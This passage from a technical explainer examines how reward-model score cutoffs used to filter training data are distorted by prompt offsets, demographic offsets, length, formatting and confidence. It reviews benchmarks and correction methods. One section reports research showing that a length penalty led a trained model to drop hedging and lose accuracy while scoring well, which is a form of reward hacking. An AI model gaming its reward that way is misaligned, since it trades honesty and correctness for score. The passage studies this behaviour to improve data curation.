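Even responses written for the black or female version of a prompt scored higher when paired with the white or male version. Averaging the two rows for race, and the two for gender, gives a constant preference of about 0.24 points for the white and male versions. Half the difference between the rows in each pair is the bonus for matching the original prompt, about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender.

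The constant preference is a prompt offset. It can't reflect the quality of the answer here, because the answer's text is the same and the task doesn't depend on race or gender. The offset means that a response scoring within about a quarter of a point of a cutoff can pass when the prompt specifies a man and fail when it specifies a woman. Demir and colleagues tested one reward model and two demographic contrasts, so other scorers may have smaller or larger offsets.

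### What a cutoff does to the mix of prompts

When scores depend heavily on the prompt, a cutoff tends to keep or reject a prompt's responses together. Suppose there are four responses per prompt, scores follow a bell curve, and the cutoff keeps 30 percent of all responses. The between-prompt share then determines how many prompts disappear from the dataset:

| Between-prompt share | Prompts with no response kept | Prompts with all four kept |
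|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 1% |
| 0.26, as in HelpSteer's human ratings | 33% | 3% |
| 0.60, near the top of the range for scorers | 45% | 9% |

Each row has the same amount of data, but the data in the last row comes from far fewer prompts. Some of this concentration is justified if response quality varies between prompts, as the middle row illustrates. The rest comes from noise in the ratings or from how the scorer treats certain prompts.

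Long prompts are more likely to disappear. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B's scores were 0.25 standard deviations lower on the longer half of the HelpSteer2 prompts than on the shorter half, although human raters found the responses about equally helpful. If the scores are normally distributed, a cutoff that keeps 30 percent of the responses to short prompts would keep only 22 percent of those to long ones. A stricter cutoff that keeps 5 percent for short prompts would keep 2.9 percent for long ones, which is a proportionally larger gap. Long prompts often contain detailed requirements or background material, so a model trained on the filtered data would have fewer examples of such prompts to learn from.

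The same happens between whole datasets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a cutoff for each of six reward models to keep about 30 percent of the responses in one half of HelpSteer. The cutoffs kept 26 to 35 percent of the other half but, for five of the six models, 46 to 60 percent of HelpSteer2. The responses in the two datasets come from different sources, and those in HelpSteer2 may simply be better. A developer who merged the datasets and applied one of these cutoffs would still change the proportions of the two.

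Raw scores favor prompts with better answers. In the main HelpSteer test, where the selection has 454 places, the third of prompts with the best-rated responses got 29 to 102 more places under raw scores than when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski first subtracted a typical score for each prompt. The third with the worst-rated responses got fewer. This is an advantage for a developer who wants the best responses available, but it leaves the filtered data with fewer of the tasks that current models do badly, and a new model may need examples of those tasks most. Lowering the cutoff for hard prompts would bring some of them back, but only by accepting worse responses. If the scorer gives a kind of prompt low scores even though its responses are no worse, lowering the cutoff for that kind recovers good responses without reducing quality.

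## How do length, formatting and other surface features change a score?

Reward models learn from ordinary preference data to reward surface features. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier measurements showing that the longer response is preferred 56 to 63 percent of the time in open preference datasets. Some of this preference is deserved, since a longer answer may be more complete. But rewarding any feature that is more common in preferred responses helps lower the training loss, whether or not people chose the responses for that feature.

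Suppose a reward model could detect only length, and people preferred the longer response in 60 percent of the training comparisons. The loss is lowest when the sigmoid of the score gap equals 0.6, so the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. The longer response then gets the higher score in every pair, although people preferred it in only 60 percent. This is one way a mild imbalance in the data can become a strong link between length and score. A real reward model also detects quality, but length is much easier to detect than a subtle factual error.

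Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, give an example with real scores. The prompt is about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum physics, and the reward model is URM-LLaMa-3-8B:

| Response | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence presenting the cat as an illustration of quantum superposition | Yes | 4.48 |
| The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" | No | 4.47 |
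| The wrong sentence plus a clause on the paradoxes of quantum mechanics | No | 4.66 |

The error lowers the score by 0.01 points, while the extra clause raises it by 0.19. Only the long wrong answer passes a cutoff of 4.6, and the correct answer also passes if the cutoff is 4.475. No cutoff accepts the correct answer and rejects the long wrong one. Scoring against a reference response would cancel the increase from the extra clause only if the reference's score were raised by a similar amount.

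### Testing style against correctness

RM-Bench, a benchmark by Liu, Yao and colleagues, measures how often style outweighs correctness. It has 1,327 prompts on general knowledge, math, code and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers. For the knowledge questions, the team had it insert factual errors into correct answers, and people checked the results. For math and code, the team sampled many answers and kept one right and one wrong. On safety prompts, the wrong answer either refuses a harmless request or complies with a harmful one.

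Every answer comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold text. For the knowledge questions, the correct answers average 40, 351 and 423 tokens (words or pieces of words) in these styles. Pairing each version of the correct answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, in three groups:

- **Easy:** the correct answer has the more elaborate style.
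- **Normal:** both answers have the same style.
- **Hard:** the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

A reward model that judged only style would get 100 percent on the easy split, about 50 percent on the normal split and 0 percent on the hard split. One that ignored style would have about the same accuracy on all three.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, report results for eight existing reward models and two of their own. The table below combines some of these with results from Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, for the Tulu-3 model, and from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) for the last three rows:

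| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 91.9 | 73.8 | 33.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 92.2 | 76.5 | 47.8 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| WildReward-8B | 83.5 | 78.4 | 69.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
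| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

On the hard split, where the wrong answer looks better, the first three models give it the higher score more than half the time. RewardBench scores are a poor guide to this weakness. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model gets 94.3 percent on RewardBench and WildReward-8B gets 86.0 percent, yet WildReward-8B is 27.6 points better on the hard split. Peng and colleagues trained WildReward-8B on users' reactions in real conversations, and suggest that it is less sensitive to style because users complain about long answers that are wrong.

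The reward models in the last two rows largely avoid this bias. Their developers trained them on 26 million preference pairs selected with human and automatic checks, and the 40M version also used pairs whose labels they had reversed. The same 26 million pairs did not remove the bias from the Qwen3 version, which still has a gap of 22 points between easy and hard. Language-model judges can also do well. In *Skill-RM* (2026), a judge built on Qwen3.5-27B averages 91.5 percent over the whole benchmark, close to the 92.8 percent of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

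Like RewardBench, RM-Bench only compares answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't directly measure errors at a cutoff. When a wrong answer outscores a correct one, any cutoff between the two scores accepts the wrong answer and rejects the correct one. The 27-billion-parameter model scored 42.1 percent on the hard pairs, so such cutoffs exist for more than half of them, but a developer's cutoff may lie above or below both scores. Even when a model ranks the correct answer higher, the wrong answer may also pass the cutoff.

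### When longer answers lose points

Newer reward models can have the opposite length bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school math problems. Each problem had a correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer. The padded answers averaged 477 words, against 171 for the originals. If length didn't matter, a reward model would rank the padded and original correct answers above the incorrect one equally often.

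An older model, based on the DeBERTa network, was no better than chance at ranking the original correct answers above incorrect ones, but it usually succeeded when the correct answers were padded. Several newer models, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with the padded answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect and make a model penalize length. The penalty can put a correct answer below a wrong one, which is a problem even if padding deserves a lower score because it adds no information.

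Padding a math answer lowers the score this Skywork model gives it, but across responses to many different prompts, the model's scores rise with length (correlation 0.27). A cutoff could therefore favor long responses overall and still reject a correct answer because it is wordy. The correlation isn't necessarily a bias, since the longer responses may be better or may answer different kinds of prompts.

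### Paragraphs, prompt overlap, exclamation marks and bold text

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, measured five features with simple counts. They counted the characters in a response, the double line breaks that separate paragraphs, the exclamation marks and the double asterisks that mark bold text. For overlap with the prompt, they calculated the share of a response's tokens that also appear in the prompt. They then divided RewardBench pairs according to whether the preferred response had more or less of each feature than the rejected one. The table gives accuracy in the two cases, with "more" first:

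| Feature | FsfairX (7B) | GRM (2B) | INF-ORM (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 95.1 / 77.9 | 89.9 / 89.3 | 96.7 / 95.7 |
| Paragraphs | 93.2 / 75.6 | 92.8 / 90.7 | 97.8 / 93.9 |
| Overlap with the prompt | 79.5 / 82.5 | 92.2 / 89.9 | 97.4 / 95.7 |
| Exclamation marks | 90.8 / 71.1 | 94.3 / 85.6 | 97.9 / 90.7 |
| Bold text | 94.0 / 66.7 | 94.0 / 100.0 | 98.0 / 66.7 |

FsfairX does much worse when the better response is shorter or has fewer paragraphs. All three models do 7 to 20 points worse when the better response has fewer exclamation marks. Overlap with the prompt matters little, and its effect on FsfairX is in the other direction. The second number for bold text is probably unreliable, because the values are exactly two thirds and 100 percent, which would fit a group of only three pairs.

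These gaps don't isolate the effect of each feature. The two groups contain different pairs, and one group may be harder. Features also occur together; for example, longer responses tend to have more paragraphs.

Fein and colleagues tested the effect of expressing doubt by adding a phrase to otherwise unchanged answers. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6 percent on average. The models also scored wrong answers higher without the phrase than with it. A cutoff on such scores would tend to remove honest statements of uncertainty from training data.

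The same team found that scores also depend slightly on how typical a response is of a particular language model's writing. The correlations were about 0.1 on average but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. If a developer applies one cutoff to responses from several language models, some models' responses may therefore pass more often because of their style.

### Correcting the scores without retraining

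The simplest correction is a length penalty. Shinoda and colleagues tested one that subtracts 0.001 points per character, so a response of 1,000 characters loses one point. They also tested subtracting the typical score for each length, estimated from responses of similar length. The estimation method, locally weighted regression, can fit a curved relationship between length and score.

Their own correction changes the activity of neurons inside the reward model. They ran 500 RewardBench examples through the model and measured how strongly each neuron's activity correlated with each of the five features. They selected the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations, fewer than 2 percent of the total. When scoring new responses, they fixed each selected neuron's activity at its median over the 500 examples. This is meant to make the model score every response as if it had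 a typical amount of each feature.

Correcting a reward model for surface features such as length and formatting can change which responses pass a cutoff. In one example, two responses explain why leaves change color in autumn. One invents an "autumn hormone" in a long answer with bold text, and the other gives the correct explanation in two plain sentences. FsfairX originally scored the wrong answer −3.031 and the correct one −3.047. After the correction, the scores were −3.125 and −3.063, so the correct answer ranked higher. But both responses pass a cutoff of −3.05 before the correction, and neither passes afterward. A developer who corrects a reward model therefore has to choose the cutoff again, even if the correction improves the ranking.

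Sun, Yu and colleagues studied formatting with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared 500 responses with and without Markdown to find features that responded strongly and consistently to the markup, then set the ten best candidates to zero during scoring. Across six reward models, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the hard split and fell by 5.1 on the easy split.

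They also tried a cruder method, subtracting the average difference in activity between formatted and plain responses. This lowered overall accuracy to between 48 and 60 percent because it also removed information about quality.

### Reweighting the training data

Wang, Donoway and Murfet leave the network's activity alone and change how much each training pair counts. They first train a reward model as usual, then estimate how its loss on each RM-Bench split would respond if one training pair had a little more weight. To do this, they sample many networks with parameters close to the trained ones. For training pair $j$ they calculate

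$$\chi_j = -\text{Cov}(\phi,\ \ell_j - L)$$

where $\phi$ is a network's loss on the benchmark split, $\ell_j$ is its loss on the training pair and $L$ is its average loss on all training pairs. The covariance is positive if networks that do relatively well on the pair also tend to do well on the split. Then $\chi_j$, the pair's susceptibility, is negative, which means that giving the pair more weight should lower the loss on the split.

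Next, they aim to raise the benchmark loss on the easy split and lower it on the normal and hard splits. They want a higher loss on the easy split because style helps a reward model there, so a model that relies less on style should do worse. They use the susceptibilities to calculate the smallest changes in the weights that should move the losses this way, then scale up these changes and train a new model with the resulting weights. For the 5.3 percent of weights that become negative, they swap the preferred and rejected responses.

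For a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, accuracy on the hard split rose by 14.2 points and accuracy on the easy split fell by 14.0. The largest side effect was on harmless requests that sound dangerous, where the correct response answers and the wrong one refuses. Easy-split accuracy on these requests fell from 96.3 to 52.2 percent. The team traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a refusal less than half as long. The method had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, even though length is a useful clue in them because a real answer is usually longer than a refusal. Resetting the weights to 1 reduced the loss from 44.1 points to 13.3 and kept the gain on the hard split.

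A second version sets separate targets for five kinds of prompt. It nearly avoids this side effect but gains less on the hard split. It also loses 4.3 points on another benchmark, RewardBench 2, while the first version loses 1.4. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours. The same weights worked well for other sizes of Gemma 2 but raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on the hard split by only 2.8 points. The targets and the main test both came from RM-Bench, so gains on other data could be smaller.

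The table compares the corrections on RM-Bench, with accuracy before and after each one:

| Correction | Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | FsfairX | 88.4 → 82.4 | 75.7 → 77.1 | 49.8 → 59.6 |
| Locally weighted regression | FsfairX | 88.4 → 59.6 | 75.7 → 74.1 | 49.8 → 80.1 |
| Neurons fixed at their median | FsfairX | 88.4 → 89.0 | 75.7 → 75.7 | 49.8 → 49.0 |
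| Neurons fixed at their median | GRM | 86.7 → 86.2 | 71.5 → 71.9 | 45.7 → 47.6 |
| Formatting features set to zero | Tulu-3 | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 |
| Reweighting, three targets | Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 |
| Reweighting, fifteen targets | Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 → 82.0 | 70.6 → 71.2 | 42.4 → 52.6 |

Accuracy on the normal split hardly changes in any row, so these corrections change how much style counts without making the reward models much better at finding errors. Some loss on the easy split is therefore a sign of success. Shinoda and colleagues present their method's small loss as an advantage, but on FsfairX the method didn't shrink the gap between easy and hard at all. Locally weighted regression overcorrects FsfairX, which then does much better when the correct answer is the plainer one.

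### Adding training pairs that separate substance from style

A reward model might find errors better if its training data contained more pairs that differ mainly in substance. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to create such pairs automatically. A language model first lists the qualities that should make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an existing answer to make it better or worse in one of these respects, changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to score the better version higher.

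The rewriting may still change length or tone, so the team adds pairs labelled as ties. They attach two answers to an unrelated question, so that neither is useful, and training pushes the two scores together. If one answer is longer or has more formatting, the reward model learns not to score it higher for that alone, and the team doesn't have to list the surface features in advance.

The method improved average RewardBench accuracy by up to 5.4 percent, with gains of up to 13.2 percent on safety and 7.2 percent on reasoning. The tied pairs may reduce the bonus for a long answer, but like other same-prompt comparisons, they do not constrain the prompt offset, the amount a prompt adds to the scores of all its responses.

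### When one correction strengthens another bias

Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one bias can lead a language model to exploit another, which they call reward bias substitution. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to get high scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens in a response. When the penalty rose from 0 to 8 points, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

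A length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models tend to favor confident answers. A model that omits "I'm not sure" uses fewer tokens, which reduces the length penalty, and may also score higher for sounding confident.

They also prove that a benchmark with a fixed set of responses cannot rule out such an effect. Their proof holds the original and corrected reward models and all the benchmark results fixed, but changes the language model that developers start from. The correction succeeds with one starting model but shifts the bias or lowers true quality with another. The proof covers RM-Bench, so the gains in the table above don't establish that the corrections would improve a language model trained on the scores. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to establish this.

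Substitution isn't inevitable. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) removed the parts of a reward model's final layer that respond to features such as length, confidence and flattery, choosing which parts to remove for each new dataset. They then trained two language models on the corrected scores. For Qwen3-4B, training on the corrected scores instead of the original ones reduced the average response from 331 to 285 words and raised a judge model's rating of its quality from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10. Sycophancy, meaning flattery or undue agreement with the user, fell from 0.08 to 0.04. The other language model also became less sycophantic, and its quality was unchanged. These ratings don't cover confidence, where Lamparth and colleagues found the harm.

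Both experiments trained language models on the scores. A cutoff only selects from existing responses, so it probably amplifies a bias less than training does, but selection can also give bad results. Lamparth and colleagues used locally weighted regression to correct the scores of five reward models, then used the corrected scores for best-of-n selection. For one model, the correction lowered accuracy on math problems by 3.6 points.

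On a set of general prompts, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score across all responses from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four newer models now gave lower scores to longer responses, and for three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. For the overall correlation to be near zero despite this, prompts with longer responses must tend to have higher scores. A cutoff on the corrected scores would then favor prompts that call for long answers, but favor the shorter answers to each prompt.

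## How well does one cutoff on raw scores separate good responses from bad?

Some developers filter training data with a single cutoff without first testing whether it suits their scorer. In *TableGPT-R1*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to answer questions about tables. They scored the answer in each training sample from 0 to 1 and kept the sample if the score was at least 0.7.

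The scorer depends on the task. For math, database queries and questions with a known answer, fixed rules check the result. If a rule returns only pass or fail, a cutoff of 0.7 has the same effect as any other cutoff between 0 and 1. For open-ended questions, a language-model judge checks the answer against criteria that a stronger model wrote for that question. The choice of 0.7 matters here, and that score may be harder to reach when a question's criteria are demanding.

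Yang and colleagues also use scores to measure difficulty. Their current model answers each question five times, and they count the question as hard if the average score is below 0.3 and easy if it is above 0.7. They then adjust the mix to 20 percent hard, 60 percent medium and 20 percent easy questions. If the judge scores answers to one kind of question too low, those questions will look harder than they are. In their account of the filtering, they don't compare these cutoffs with human labels.

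CuratorKIT (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), an open-source library for building training datasets, also uses a cutoff of 0.7 in most of its examples. Its "reward gate" uses a language-model judge to rate a response on qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and depth, and rejects the response if the average is below the cutoff. A separate "hallucination gate" checks whether the source text supports the response. For preference pairs, the reward gate requires the better response to pass and the worse one to fail. At a cutoff of 0.7, it keeps a pair with scores of 0.71 and 0.69 but drops one with 0.95 and 0.75, although the second pair has a much clearer winner.

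Neither pipeline applies the 0.7 cutoff to a Bradley–Terry model's raw score, where the number would be arbitrary. Even on a scale from 0 to 1, judges can score differently. In a companion study, *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, the CuratorKIT team (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) ran the reward gate on 3,507 examples from FaithDial, a dialogue dataset with labels for whether a response is faithful to its source text. With the cutoff fixed at 0.7, between 14 and 45 percent of the faithful responses passed, depending on which of three judge models scored them.

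The gate scores responses without the source text, and it may have been right to reject some of the faithful ones, because a faithful response can still be unhelpful. In another test, the team planted errors in about 20 percent of a set of generated question-answer pairs. For the two larger generators, the gates caught 82 to 90 percent of the answers that contradicted the source or didn't fit its domain. They caught only 24 to 42 percent of the samples with a low-quality instruction, which the reward gate is meant to catch.

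Filtering with both gates helped the trained model only slightly. When a 1.7-billion-parameter model generated the data, filtering raised the trained model's word overlap with the test answers from 0.523 to 0.539, on a scale from 0 to 1. For data from the two larger generators, the gain was 0.003, which could be noise.

### What a fair test needs

The quality labels must come from a source independent of the scorer. If a developer checks a judge's selections with the same judge or a closely related model, responses favored by a shared bias will be counted as good. The labels must also be comparable between prompts, which is why the Reddit votes discussed earlier were a poor standard.

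The test also has to pool responses to different prompts, as the cutoff does. Many reward-model benchmarks don't do this. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) evaluates its scorers on four benchmarks, three of which measure how often a scorer picks the best response to a prompt. Only the fourth, ReaLMistake, which tests whether a scorer can detect errors, compares responses to different prompts.

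That measure is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen good response scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. The name refers to the area under a curve that plots the share of good responses accepted against the share of bad ones accepted as the cutoff moves from strict to lenient. A value of 1 means some cutoff separates the two groups perfectly, and random scores would give 0.5.

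In the earlier example with two prompts, annotators rated the responses to A 4, 3 and 2, and the responses to B 3, 2 and 1. Suppose a rating of 3 or more counts as good. There are then three good and three bad responses, which make nine good–bad pairs. With A's scores fixed at 6, 5 and 4, the result depends on the prompt offset for B:

| Scores for B | Same-prompt pairs in the right order | Good–bad pairs in the right order | ROC-AUC |
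|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0.5, −1 (original) | All | 8 of 9 | 0.89 |
| 5, 3.5, 2 (3 added) | All | 9 of 9 | 1.00 |
| 12, 10.5, 9 (10 added) | All | 5 of 9 | 0.56 |

ROC-AUC distinguishes the three versions, but it would not change if someone added 10 to all six scores. It therefore measures whether a good cutoff exists, but not where it is. To evaluate a particular cutoff such as 0.7, a developer needs to know how many good responses it rejects and how many bad ones it accepts.

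For choosing training data, a more direct measure is the average quality of the responses that the developer keeps. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski built their Poolwise protocol around it. If $K$ is the number of responses to keep and $u_i$ is the outside quality label of response $i$, then

$$U = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{kept}} u_i$$

Poolwise sorts all the responses by score, keeps the top $K$, breaks ties by a rule that ignores the labels, and calculates $U$. To estimate the uncertainty, it resamples the prompts and repeats the whole selection on each sample. It reports accuracy on same-prompt pairs separately, so readers can see when the two measures disagree.

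### Results on HelpSteer

The main Poolwise test keeps the top 30 percent of the HelpSteer responses, or 454 of 1,512. On the 0-to-4 helpfulness scale, a random selection would average 2.83. Sorting by the helpfulness ratings themselves gives the highest possible average, 3.73. This is below 4 because only about 330 responses are rated 4, so the rest of the 454 are rated 3.

The six main reward models selected sets with averages between 3.20 and 3.33:

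| Reward model | Trained on | Average rating of kept set | Lost through allocation | Lost through ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-8B | Ratings | 3.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 3.31 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| URM-8B | Ratings | 3.28 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Pairs | 3.27 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Pairs | 3.24 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Tulu-3-8B | Pairs | 3.20 | 0.48 | 0.06 |

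These selections achieve 41 to 56 percent of the possible improvement over random choice. Two recent language-model judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, were in the same range, at 3.23 and 3.26. Raw scores, including those from models trained only on pairs, are therefore useful for filtering, but they are far from a reliable measure of quality.

All three models trained on ratings did better than all three trained on pairs, as one would expect if ratings help to fix the prompt offsets. However, the training data for the top two models, ArmoRM and DPA, included HelpSteer ratings, which may have given them an advantage on this dataset.

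The last two columns of the table divide the gap between each model's selection and the perfect one into losses from allocation and losses from ordering. Allocation is how many responses to each prompt are kept, and ordering is how the model ranks the responses to one prompt. Suppose a developer wants to keep three of the six responses in the two-prompt example. Selecting by the original scores keeps all three responses to A, whose ratings of 4, 3 and 2 average 3. The best possible selection keeps two from A and one from B, with ratings of 4, 3 and 3 that average 3.33. The ranking within each prompt was already right, so the whole loss comes from allocation, with one response too many kept from A.

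On HelpSteer, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept each model's ranking of the responses to each prompt and used the human ratings to find the best number to take from the top. Taking that number would improve the average by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the rankings as well would add only 0.04 to 0.06 points.

The rankings still contain many errors. ArmoRM, for instance, ordered only about 76 percent of same-prompt pairs correctly in one half of the data. Ranking errors matter little here because there are only 1.2 places per prompt on average. An ideal allocation can skip a prompt if the model ranked a poor response first, and use the place for a good response to another prompt.

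The allocation figures are also an upper limit on what a developer could gain in practice, because the ideal allocation uses ratings that a developer filtering new data wouldn't have. Each rating comes from one annotator, so some of the apparent gain is due to choosing responses that a generous annotator happened to rate. Even a scorer that measured the true quality of every response perfectly would probably select a set with an average below 3.73.

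The differences between prompts in the raw scores can be useful even when allocation is poor. Removing them by reference centering made the selected sets worse for all six models.

### Using a cutoff on new data

Keeping the top 30 percent requires scoring the whole pool first, while a fixed cutoff can accept or reject each response as it arrives. A developer can combine the two by finding the score that keeps 30 percent of one dataset and applying it as a cutoff to later data. In the transfer test described earlier, cutoffs set this way accepted a far larger share of HelpSteer2 than of HelpSteer for five of the six models.

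This is no mistake if the HelpSteer2 responses are better, which the ratings of the accepted responses help to check. The table gives averages over two versions of the test, one for each half of HelpSteer:

| Reward model | Share of HelpSteer2 kept | Average rating of kept set, HelpSteer → HelpSteer2 | Kept responses rated below 2, HelpSteer → HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 3.24 → 3.39 | 2.0% → 3.6% |
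| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 47% | 3.28 → 3.33 | 1.3% → 4.5% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 49% | 3.20 → 3.25 | 1.5% → 6.7% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 55% | 3.35 → 3.29 | 1.1% → 4.5% |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 56% | 3.32 → 3.20 | 1.1% → 8.3% |
| URM-8B | 59% | 3.28 → 3.36 | 1.8% → 3.6% |

The average rating of the accepted responses changed by at most 0.15 points, even when the share accepted almost doubled. By this measure, the cutoffs transferred fairly well, and the higher pass rates look largely justified. But the share of accepted responses rated below 2 rose for every model. A developer who cares about average quality might accept this, but one who needs to keep out nearly all bad responses would have to reset the cutoff.

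The figures for bad responses on HelpSteer rest on very few cases, since 1 percent of those kept from one half is only two or three responses. The two datasets also used different annotators and rating procedures, so a rating of 3 may not mean quite the same thing in both. Within these limits, the test supports checking a cutoff on a labelled sample of any new dataset to see how many responses it accepts and how many of those are bad.

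### Does benchmark accuracy identify the best selector?

A developer choosing a reward model will probably look at its benchmark accuracy first. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this approach on nine scorers, choosing the one with the highest RewardBench accuracy gave a selected set 0.04 to 0.09 points below the best available. That loss is sizeable, since only 0.13 points separate the best and worst of the six main models.

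Peng and colleagues report RewardBench scores of 93.1 percent for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and 86.0 percent for their own WildReward-8B. In the Poolwise test on HelpSteer, however, both models selected sets with the same average rating, 3.24.

Accuracy on same-prompt pairs from the developer's own kind of data is a better guide to choosing a scorer than a general benchmark, but the scorer with the highest pair accuracy may not select the best responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose a scorer on one half of the HelpSteer prompts and measured the quality of the responses it selected on the other half. Choosing the scorer by the quality of its selected set instead of its pair accuracy improved the result by an average of 0.04 points (95 percent interval, 0.007 to 0.079).

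This gain comes from a single decision. In one half of the data, both methods chose ArmoRM. In the other half, choosing by pair accuracy led to DPA, whose selection averaged 3.32, while choosing by selected quality led to ArmoRM, whose selection averaged 3.40. The difference disappeared when the team removed 57 prompts whose four responses all had the same rating. Such prompts don't affect pair accuracy, because no response is better than another, but they matter for pooled selection, where a developer would want all four responses if they were all rated 4 and none if they were all rated 1.

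### Predicting which users are satisfied

Peng and colleagues wanted WildReward's scores to be comparable across conversations, so that one cutoff could filter out unacceptable responses in all of them. They tested this on 948 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and chatbots. Each test case contains the conversation so far, the user's latest request, the chatbot's response, and a label for whether the user reacted positively or negatively.

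To make the labels, the team sampled 5,000 cases held out of training and used another language model, gpt-oss-120b, to classify the user's next message. They left out cases with no clear reaction and removed some negative ones to balance them with the positive ones. Two of the researchers then checked about 1,000 cases by hand and removed complaints that reflected personal taste rather than a poor response.

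WildReward separated positive cases from negative ones better than reward models trained on preference pairs, with a clearly higher ROC-AUC. Peng and colleagues attribute this to training on a single satisfaction scale for all conversations.

However, the test favors WildReward, because the test labels come from the same procedure as WildReward's training labels. The other models had not learned to predict these labels. WildReward could also learn the procedure's quirks. For example, if a user's message is unclear, the instructions allow gpt-oss-120b to label the response using its own judgment, so some labels may reflect that judgment rather than the user's.

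A scorer could also do well without judging the response accurately. Its input includes the conversation so far, and a user who has already complained twice may be likely to complain again. Recognizing such conversations would raise ROC-AUC, but it would also make a cutoff reject good responses to demanding users. Testing each scorer with the response removed would show how much of the result comes from the conversation alone.

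The selection includes only clear reactions, which are unusual. In a separate sample of 10,000 WildChat cases, 82 percent of the users' next messages expressed no opinion of the response, 17 percent were negative and 1 percent were positive. A real pipeline would also have to apply the cutoff to the large group of responses that drew no clear reaction, where acceptable and unacceptable responses are probably harder to tell apart.

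The Poolwise test is a more independent comparison because HelpSteer's annotators supplied its labels. WildReward averages 3.24 on it, which is within the range of the three main models trained on pairs and below all three trained on ratings. WildReward's advantage in predicting users' reactions did not carry over to selecting responses that annotators found helpful.

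## How is a response scored against a reference, and what does the comparison cancel?

In the HelpSteer test, reward models lost far more by keeping the wrong number of responses to each prompt than by ranking the responses to a prompt badly. Prompt offsets can cause this kind of error, and a developer can remove them by comparing each response with a reference response to the same prompt. The reference-relative score is the difference between the two raw scores:

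$$s(x,y) = r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})$$

An offset $c(x)$ shifts both scores by the same amount, so it cancels in their difference, $s$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the sigmoid of $s$ is the predicted chance that a person would prefer the response to the reference.

In the earlier example, the responses to prompt A scored 6, 5 and 4, and those to prompt B scored 2, 0.5 and −1. Suppose the reference for A scores 5.5 and the reference for B scores 0:

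| Response | Raw score | Reference-relative score | Chance of beating the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, best | 6 | +0.5 | 0.62 |
| A, middle | 5 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| A, worst | 4 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| B, best | 2 | +2 | 0.88 |
| B, middle | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.62 |
| B, worst | −1 | −1 | 0.27 |

A raw cutoff of 3 kept every response for A and none for B. Keeping only the responses that score higher than their reference leaves one for A and two for B. Adding 5 to all of B's scores no longer changes which responses are kept, because the reference score for B also rises, to 5.

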